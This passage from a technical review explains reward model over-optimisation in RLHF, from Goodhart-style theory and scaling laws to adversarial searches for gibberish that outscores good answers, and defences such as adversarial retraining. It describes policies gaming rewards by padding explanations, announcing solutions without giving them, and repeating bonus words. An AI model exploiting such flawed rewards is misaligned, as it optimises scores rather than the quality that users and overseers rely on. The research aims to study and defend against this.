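Halving every score would remove the exaggeration without changing which response wins. Aouad and colleagues use a general version of this correction in their theory, defining the proxy as the expected true reward given all the comparisons. This proxy's score for whichever response the optimiser picks equals the true reward on average. A fitted reward head only approximates this proxy, under assumptions such as linearity that may fail far from the rated responses.

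### Heavy-tailed errors

The harm also depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that optimising a reward with heavy-tailed errors can produce no real gain.

To see why, compare how much quality helps a response pass a reward threshold under two error distributions. Suppose first that errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 10. A response with a quality of 3 needs an error of 7 instead of 10, which is more than 100 billion times as likely, so passing the threshold is strong evidence of quality. Now suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² and the threshold is 1,000. A quality of 3 reduces the required error to 997, which is only 0.6 per cent more likely. Nearly every response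 that passes does so because of its error, and the expected quality of passing responses is about the same as that of a random response. The proof requires the errors to be independent of quality and to have a much heavier tail than quality does.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. With the same 1/x² errors, the starting policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a million responses. A new policy that does so once in a hundred responses has an average proxy reward about 20 higher, but a KL divergence of only 0.08. Using errors above a million, a policy can get the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015. The quality of its other responses doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. For a normal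 distribution, by contrast, raising the average by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2, or 50 for a gain of 10 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 chatbot responses scores that looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and the chatbot's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chatbot and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might find higher-scoring strings.

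A linear head's scores are bounded if the embeddings have bounded length, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a bounded error can still be larger than any real difference in quality.

### Why true quality can fall

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Yet in experiments, true quality falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors depend on quality. In an example adapted from theirs, quality has a standard normal distribution, and only mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, have errors, which have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A response with a score of 10 is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a huge error, and its expected quality is below 1.

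We should expect this kind of dependence from a reward over embeddings. If the true reward is linear with weights *w* and the fitted weights are *ŵ*, the error at embedding *e* is (*ŵ* − *w*)·*e*, so the error, like quality, is a function of the embedding. If the true reward is not linear, the error can also grow with a response's distance from the data, as the distance bound allows.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra words stop helping beyond some length. Suppose x is an answer's length in standard deviations above average, the proxy reward is x and the true reward is x − 0.2x². Lengths have a normal distribution, and optimisation shifts their average by m without changing their spread. The KL divergence is then m²/2, and the average true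 reward changes by m − 0.2m². As m grows, the average proxy reward keeps rising, but the average true reward peaks at m = 2.5 (KL divergence 3.1) and returns to its starting level at m = 5 (KL divergence 12.5).

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To convert a number of draws into a KL divergence, sort the policy's possible responses by proxy score and give each its quantile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw has an equal chance of landing anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density:

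KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 60,000 draws, the most Gao and colleagues used, this gives 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0. Multiplying the number of draws by ten adds only about 2.3.

The formula for the divergence doesn't depend on the quality of the reward. Choosing by random scores would move the policy as far as choosing by a perfect reward, so the divergence measures how strongly a process selects, not whether it selects for anything useful.

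*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the policy has many possible responses and each is unlikely. If a question has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 10 for 60,000 draws. The formula can therefore greatly overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the original policy on short factual questions.

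### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, optimised by best-of-n in some experiments and by reinforcement learning in others. The gold model's labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won the comparison. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

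reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve has the same form as the answer-length example, where α is 1.41 and β is 0.4. The first term explains the early gains, and the second makes the curve turn down.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so its decline is more gradual relative to the divergence at which it peaks.

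The best-of-n formula was chosen using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Both formulas describe the gold score. The proxy score was harder to predict, although it eventually rose roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Selecting for noise lowers α because part of each gain in the proxy score is not real, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the β term to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

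Larger proxies were more robust. With 90,000 training comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though no simple formula related the constants to the amount of data. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons was much better. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data.

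The policy's size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The six-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models. They also warn that their laws may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

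### What later work confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results don't show which of the two is better. Policies with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Wang and colleagues note that performance under these methods can start to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete.

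Khalaf and colleagues tried to explain why the curve of true quality against optimisation should have a single peak. Their theorem covers best-of-n and several similar methods, and allows true quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem does not require it.

The theorem also needs an unlisted condition, that average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose responses are useless in the bottom half by proxy score, good from there to the 99th percentile, useless from there to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-8 then returns a good response 92 per cent of the time, best-of-500 less than 6 per cent of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always. A developer who finds one peak in quality therefore can't be sure it is the only one.

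The largest change to the 2022 account concerns data. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then M comparisons and a KL budget of K can support a gain of at most

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Below the limit set by the data, the bound grows with √K, like the early part of the 2022 curves. Above it, a larger budget adds nothing. The return on data is very low: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

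A best-of-n experiment tested this using up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0 per cent, √M 80.3 per cent and M 57.1 per cent. The experiment clearly rules out fast growth with data, but for that proxy it can't distinguish √(log M) from log M. The larger proxies favoured √(log M) when labels were noiseless. The pattern also held approximately when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

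The theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about a response that nobody rated. The purpose of a reward over embeddings is to provide that information, so it is surprising that the formula fits real reward models so well. The experiments also trained no policies. They used best-of-n and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, but reweighting can't produce a response that the starting policy didn't write.

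Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses helps most in the first few rounds. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to the final gold score if the constants stayed the same. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. This loosely fits the predicted gain, which rises by 1.1βd from one round to three but only 0.5βd from three to five. The most robust variant restarted each round from the original policy, although this left less room for optimisation.

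A reward model's accuracy on validation tests is still a poor guide to its robustness under optimisation. Wang and colleagues describe recent experiments with reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring a response. These models did consistently better on validation tests than versions that gave only a score, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when policies were optimised against them.

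### How far different optimisers can go

The same reward can be safe for one optimiser and unsafe for another, because optimisers differ in which responses they can reach.

| Optimiser | What it can select | Limit on choosing a rare bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Picking from a fixed list | Any response on the list | The response must be on the list |
| Best-of-n | Anything the starting policy might write | At most n times its original probability |
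| Reinforcement learning | Any text the policy can learn to write | No fixed limit without a KL penalty or early stopping |
| Gradient ascent on the vector | Any point in the embedding space | None, and the point may match no text |

With a fixed list, a developer can have a person check every option, and even a badly wrong reward can at worst pick the worst option on the list. Best-of-n gives a weaker guarantee, which is that no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If that policy writes a particular nonsensical response that the reward model overrates once in a million samples, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a thousand runs. Best-of-n would need around e^1,340 samples to have a good chance of finding the string that Kwa and colleagues constructed for Starling.

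Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. In the answer-length example, an ordinary reinforcement learning run could pass both the divergence where quality peaks and the one where all the gain is lost. Best-of-n would need about 60 draws to reach the first and about 730,000 to reach the second.

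A method that moves further from the initial policy doesn't always give a worse result. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher than best-of-n's.

Gradient ascent on the embedding repeatedly moves a vector in the direction that raises the score fastest, without producing any text. For a linear head, this is always the direction of the weight vector w, so moving a distance s adds ‖w‖s to the score. In the first wine-stain example, moving answer A's embedding a distance of 3 this way raises the score from 1.7 to 8.4, whether or not any text has the resulting embedding.

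Fixing the length of the vector stops the score from growing forever, but the best vector then points exactly along the weights, which real text may never do. If a system has to turn the vector back into text, it might choose the response with the nearest embedding, whose score could be far lower. Gradient ascent is therefore a severe test of a reward head, but a high score found this way doesn't prove that a policy could exploit the same error. (A boosted-tree head has no useful gradient, since its score is flat between jumps.)

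### Sharp maxima in the policy's parameters

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, argues that a policy that hacks its reward often sits at a sharp maximum, where a small change to the policy's parameters would greatly lower its average proxy reward. These parameters are the weights of the model that writes the responses, so a reward can be very smooth over embeddings and still give a policy a sharp maximum.

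*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a small earlier experiment, had found something similar. It trained copies of GPT-2 on a reward for positive sentiment plus a bonus for every use of the word "Nietzsche", which the copies learned to repeat endlessly. Large changes to their parameters lowered the reward much more steeply than in copies trained without the bonus, although small changes had similar effects in both groups. The bonus had no upper limit, so the copies that exploited it also had more reward to lose.

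Ackermann and colleagues support their claim with a three-step argument. Penalising the size of the gradient steers training towards flat maxima. Under certain conditions, a policy at a flat maximum rarely writes two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. And if the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, any pair of responses within a distance δ whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ, must involve an error. If such pairs make up a share P of the policy's output, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

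2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.2 and P = 0.1, the extra loss is at least 0.02. That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing, so the theorem gives a direction for training but says little about how much accuracy it will gain.

The method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient length from the policy's objective. The table gives results in per cent for four of the experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models. The chat figures are win rates against reference answers, and the maths figures are true accuracy on school problems.

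| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths, automatic checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

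The gradient penalty did best in all four, and helped most where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without any penalty, the policy trained on the language-model judge gave almost no correct answers. The chat results are slightly weaker evidence, because the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, both supplied the preferences and judged the final answers.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the link with accuracy more directly in a separate experiment. While a policy trained on summaries, they periodically reset the reference point of its KL penalty to the current policy. Between resets, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses all fell together. The theory predicts this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement. A one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time with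 resets and 62.2 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three policies tested, but made almost no difference to the third, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

The theory has acknowledged gaps. It assumes that the policy's outputs vary continuously with a normal distribution, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also needs a distance between responses under which the true reward is smooth, which is hard to define when one wrong symbol can ruin a proof. Most importantly, it doesn't rule out a maximum that is flat but wrong. If a reward overrates all long answers by a similar amount, a policy that writes long answers could be at a flat maximum.

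Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the direction of the parameter changes matters more than the flatness of the region where they end. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole that earned reward without real problem-solving. For each weight matrix, they compared the main direction of change from the start of training to step 20 with that from the start to step 80. In a run without hacking, the similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it was below 0.1.

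The remedy first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions. The table shows true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Highest value | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
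| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Here the gradient penalty only delayed the collapse, possibly because a reliable loophole creates a flat, wrong maximum, a case Ackermann and colleagues could not exclude. The comparison also favours the new method, because only the new method had clean examples to learn from. The study is preliminary and covers one model, and its loophole was in the training setup, not in a reward learned from preferences. A change of direction may also result from hacking, since a policy that switches from solving problems to exploiting a loophole has to learn something different.

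### Does a reward have to be right everywhere?

People disagree about how accurate a learned reward needs to be. Optimists argue that human values are less fragile when developers specify them in a model's latent space, its internal space of representations, than in a hand-written program. One wrong character can break a program completely, but a slightly wrong direction in a latent space still represents something close to the intended concept. On this view, human demonstrations and preference training together can keep a system's behaviour good enough, and developers can correct mistakes as they appear.

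Small errors in a linear reward do little harm. Suppose the true weights are (2, −1) and the learned ones are (2, −0.8). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.997, so moving any distance along the learned direction gives 99.7 per cent of the largest gain in true reward possible over that distance. Strong optimisation therefore keeps increasing the true reward, provided that the true reward stays linear as far as the optimiser goes.

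In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation, because an approximate reward is fine if it is approximately right everywhere. More precisely, if the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every available option, the option with the highest proxy reward has a true reward within 2ε of the best, however hard the optimiser searches. Problems arise when the error is small near the data but large elsewhere. The dialogue does not directly answer the latent-space view, but its argument implies that this view has to assume the error is small for every available option.

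The other participant in the dialogue objects with a personal example. They measured good reading by pages read per day and ended up choosing lighter books. This seems like a failure of approximation, since light books are ordinary. Whether it counts as poor generalisation depends on which books the measure was based on. Either way, the measure was badly wrong about options that were easy to reach, so it would fail the 2ε condition.

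The same participant suggests that enough examples might fix a concept along every dimension that matters, even if many others stay open. An AI trained on a trillion examples of happy people might create happy simulated people, which the participant would accept, but it would be a disaster if it created people who only appeared happy and had no experiences. The participant hopes the data would settle whether the people must have experiences, even if they didn't settle whether the people can be simulated. So for a reward over embeddings, the comparisons have to test every direction in which quality can change, which a few thousand comparisons are unlikely to do.

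The first participant's main worry is that strong training on human ratings would probably produce an AI that pursues high ratings, even when the raters are wrong. If the examples instead made the AI pursue the right concept of happiness, the result might be acceptable. The gold-model experiments can't settle which would happen, because they treat the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people want as a further source of over-optimisation that their experiments leave out.

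A reward doesn't have to be "right everywhere" for optimisation to work. The dialogue allows for larger errors among options that both the proxy and the true reward rate as very bad, since the optimiser won't choose them. But no bad option within the optimiser's reach can score above the good ones. A reward can meet this condition when the optimiser picks from a list of 20 answers and fail it under reinforcement learning, which can reach many more.

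A third argument is that the design itself is the mistake, because no realistic grader could meet the condition for a very capable agent. If an agent's goal is to find the plan its grader rates highest, a bad plan that the grader wrongly rates highly serves that goal as well as a good plan with the same rating. This would be true even of a simple goal such as making diamonds, because the agent would be searching for plans that the grader predicts will produce diamonds. Improving the grader makes such errors rarer, but a more capable agent searches more widely and so is more likely to find those that remain. The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds directly and uses its own judgement to choose among plans, without treating a high rating as the goal.

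This argument is about how an agent makes decisions, and doesn't by itself rule out using a reward during training. A policy trained by reinforcement learning becomes more likely to repeat what scored well, but it need not aim to score well. Best-of-n searches for the highest rating, but only among n ordinary responses. Gradient ascent on a vector comes closest to the unrestricted search that the argument is about. The 2022 policies probably didn't aim to score well, but their gold scores still fell because training itself selected for the reward's errors.

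## Nonsense that scores higher than good answers

Gao and colleagues found a reward model's errors by training ordinary policies and watching the gold score fall. Researchers can also look for errors directly, with an automated search for bad text that a reward model scores highly. These searches have found gibberish that leading reward models score higher than careful answers from a strong chatbot.

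### Gibberish against a top-ranked model

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that came first on RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find high-scoring text, with the reward model's scores as the only feedback. They converted each output into something other than ordinary language before scoring it. They tested two versions of this search on 100 prompts and repeated both on a Skywork model built on Qwen. For comparison, they also scored GPT-5's answers and strings of random tokens.

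| Text | Llama-based model, average score | Beats GPT-5's answer (%) | Qwen-based model, average score | Beats GPT-5's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0 | −7.94 | 1.0 |
| Gibberish, search A | 33.64 | 97.6 | 16.86 | 97.9 |
| Gibberish, search B | 43.78 | 100 | 14.81 | 92.9 |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The search produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages, which scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The failure is obvious here, whereas a reader could mistake a padded or flattering answer for a good one.

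Kwa and colleagues' search gained only about two points on Starling, but they had warned that it covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. The newer results support that warning, though they come from different reward models.

The high scores can depend on the whole string. When Zhang and colleagues cut the search A responses for the Llama-based model to 1,792 tokens, the average score was only about 7, but with the last 256 tokens included it was above 30. A developer who tested only short strings could easily have missed the problem.

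### Every text gets a vector

A language model computes an embedding for any string of tokens, and the reward head turns any embedding into a number, whether or not the string resembles anything a rater saw. The score also comes with no estimate of how reliable it is. Search B's gibberish scores an average of 26.3 higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives odds of about 260 billion to one that a rater would prefer the gibberish, which is one of the reward model's most confident predictions even though the text is unlike anything in its training data.

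Random tokens are also far from ordinary answers, but they score badly, at −3.42, so strangeness alone doesn't earn a high reward. A coherent but poor answer could get the same score, so the low score doesn't show that the reward model is uncertain. As with response D in the earlier worked example, the score depends on where the embedding lies in directions that training never tested. Most strange vectors don't score highly, which is why a search is useful. Before search B had learned anything, only 1.1 per cent of its outputs for the Llama-based model scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

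Smoothness spreads this kind of error to texts with nearby embeddings, just as it spreads correct judgements. Suppose a head has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and scores a nonsensical text 26 points higher than a good answer. Every embedding less than 13 units from that of the nonsensical text must also outscore the good answer.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found some evidence of wide high-scoring regions in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed maths solutions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems. The high-scoring region around it had about twice the volume of the region around random tokens. However, each average score covers only eight solutions. The search raised scores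 only slightly on a seven-billion-parameter model from the same developer and failed on a Qwen model of that size, where a solution gets the score of its worst step.

### Different models, different weaknesses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for bad responses that three leading reward models score highly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores poorly. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above an alternative that a judge considered better. The table gives success rates in per cent.

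| Reward model | Typical weakness | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human figures come from 50 examples per method, so they could be off by about 10 points. The low figure of 24 per cent may reflect the judge more than the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the same text can fool a language-model judge, and here the judge and the reward model both come from the Llama family.

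These weaknesses mostly did not transfer between models. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check one reward model against another, but it is partly a result of the method, which selects responses that a second model scores poorly. A search for text that all the models score too highly might find more shared weaknesses.

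In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, which came before their study of inherited preferences, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the same method of scoring every one-token answer. The ten open reward models they tested also disagreed considerably, even when they came from the same developer. Common tokens tended to score too highly, and references to some minority groups scored too low, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. But testing every answer soon becomes impossible as answers get longer. Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows some 65 billion two-token answers.

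### Search engines have the same problem

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) groups reward models with two kinds of search model. Retrievers find passages for a query by comparing embeddings, and rerankers read the query and a passage together to score the passage's relevance. All three score texts, so they can all fail by scoring a bad text above a good one. Defining failure this way lets researchers test them with the same attacks without deciding what counts as harmful.

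Each attack edited an irrelevant passage or a rejected response until it scored higher than the right one, with a limit of 512 rounds of edits. Some attacks added typos or shuffled words. Others used the model's gradients to replace tokens, or substituted words that another language model rated as plausible in context. On models without special training, the attacks succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time for all three kinds of model. Gradient-guided attacks took an average of 16 edits on the retriever, 62 on the reranker and 94 on the reward model.

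The retriever's result suggests that similarity rewards may be easy to fool, because they also score text by cosine similarity. Fooling the retriever took the fewest edits, even though an edited passage had to outrank 8.8 million others. But the retriever was also much smaller than the reward model, with about 110 million parameters against three billion, so cosine similarity may not be the main reason it took so few edits.

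Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score 31 per cent of the time for the retriever, 21 per cent for the reranker and 2 per cent for the reward model. The reward model has presumably learned from its comparisons that irrelevant material makes an answer worse, while a search engine's training puts less weight on that.

Larger models and more training data did not reliably protect against attacks. Tamber and colleagues also tested three Skywork reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, including the Llama-based one that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Attacks with typos and shuffled words succeeded 86 per cent of the time on the one-billion-parameter model, 57 per cent on the three-billion one and 84 per cent on the eight-billion one. Even 26 million comparisons leave many kinds of text untested if they include only reasonable answers.

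### Does ordinary training reach such text?

The searches prove that high-scoring nonsense exists and that an optimiser can find it using scores alone, but not that a chatbot in ordinary training would start writing it. Zhang and colleagues' method converted every output into non-language from the start and used no KL penalty. An ordinary policy starts with fluent answers, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy samples.

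*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the KL penalty as a way to prevent the nonsensical text that can result from exploiting a flawed reward. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty should work against such text. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found had at most 133 tokens and a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly −10 per token. At that rate, a 2,048-token string would have a log-probability of about −20,000, and a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of about 20,000. An extra 26 points of reward would outweigh the penalty only if its multiplier were below about 0.0013. Tamber and colleagues used multipliers of 0.01 and 0.02, on rescaled rewards. Repetition makes text easier to predict, so the penalty for Zhang and colleagues' strings could be much smaller.

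To compare their search with ordinary over-optimisation, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In their simulation with a gold reward model, these policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The answers were not necessarily worse than the starting policy's. Only 1 to 3 per cent of them scored above average on the proxy but in the bottom 5 per cent on the gold model. With the three leading reward models, human judges counted 18 to 24 per cent of attacks from over-optimised policies as successful, a far smaller share than for the deliberate search.

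Ordinary training can fail badly without producing gibberish. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition maths problems, using only the scores of a process reward model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4 per cent. The solutions were readable and elaborate but wrong. On new problems, rewording the solutions without changing the maths removed 43 per cent of the gain in score, so much of the gain came from style.

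With the Qwen reward model, the policy learned to announce a step-by-step solution and then stop without giving one. Within 100 training steps, these empty responses earned a perfect score. The same reward model had resisted the search for token strings, so a reward model that passes that kind of test can still be exploited in training. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, which had few correct solutions to learn from. With easier problems, it might have been less likely to exploit the reward model.

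*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studied which checker errors a policy exploits in a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. The policy had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an action by citing the facts that decided it. One faulty checker did not penalise extra, irrelevant facts. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

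Another checker tested only whether the policy named the right decision. When comparing explanations, it did no better than guessing, while the checker that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation only 21 per cent of the time. Yet the less accurate checker did less damage, leaving the true score at 0.71. It soon gave every explanation full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit a checker when it over-rewards behaviour they can reach. These checkers did not score embeddings, but the same reasoning suggests that a modest bonus for confident prose may be more dangerous than an enormous one for multilingual code fragments.

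### Retraining on the errors

Adversarial training adds the bad text that a search finds to the reward model's training data. In Adv-RM, the loop works as follows:

1. Search for responses that the reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.
2. Keep those on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that scores above average, and label the ordinary response as preferred.
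4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Search for weaknesses in the new model and repeat.

The new pairs need no human labels, so the method relies on disagreement between the reward models being a sign of poor quality. In a simulation with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for responses that the search found, but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. Comparing two reward models can therefore reveal some unreliable scores that a single model would not, but mainly for very unusual text.

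The reward head is so wrong about the new pairs that they have a large effect on its weights. They lower the score in a direction that the original comparisons may never have covered. But 1,000 similar pairs cover only a few directions. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more such pairs made later policies worse, probably because the pairs lacked variety.

Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. In the simulation, the policies' highest gold score improved only a little, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole process, including training the final policy, took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The extra computation seems worthwhile if it saves a developer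 from guessing when to stop training.

The second round of searching found weaknesses in the reward model that the first round had produced. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped. Weaknesses may have remained, because the search can't find a response that both reward models overrate, and a stronger search may succeed where a weaker one fails. For example, Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever to resist typos and shuffled words. A search of up to 128 steps beat it 9 per cent of the time, but a wider search of up to 512 steps beat it 78 per cent of the time.

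They also tested whether training against one attack protects against others. Training against token swaps did little to stop inserted sentences from raising a reward model's score. Training against inserted sentences almost entirely stopped this and helped somewhat with the other attacks. Training the model to give paraphrases the same score, which had helped Wu and colleagues with reworded text, gave little protection. Combining four kinds of adversarial training, without the paraphrase training, worked best overall. The table gives attack success rates for the reward model in per cent, with the average number of edits in brackets.

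| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 93.3 (98) | 62.7 (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3 (94) | 64.7 (272) |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3 (49) | 97.0 (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33 | 0.03 |

The combined training made every attack harder, but plausible substitutions still nearly always worked. Such substitutions tend to produce more readable text than the other edits, so they may be closer to what a policy could learn to write. On ordinary benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the three-billion-parameter reward model and rose by 0.9 points for an eight-billion-parameter one.

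The benefit for chatbots was small. Policies trained on the more robust eight-billion-parameter reward models stayed closer to their starting point. A language-model judge preferred their answers in about 46 per cent of comparisons and those of policies trained on the ordinary reward model in 39 to 43 per cent, with the rest tied.

A method that needs fewer resources uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) looked for good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high. They started from the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, and adding the new pairs made the dataset about 10 per cent larger. On average, the retrained models were less affected by padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, but slightly more affected by capital letters. Accuracy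 on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other, a difference of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512.

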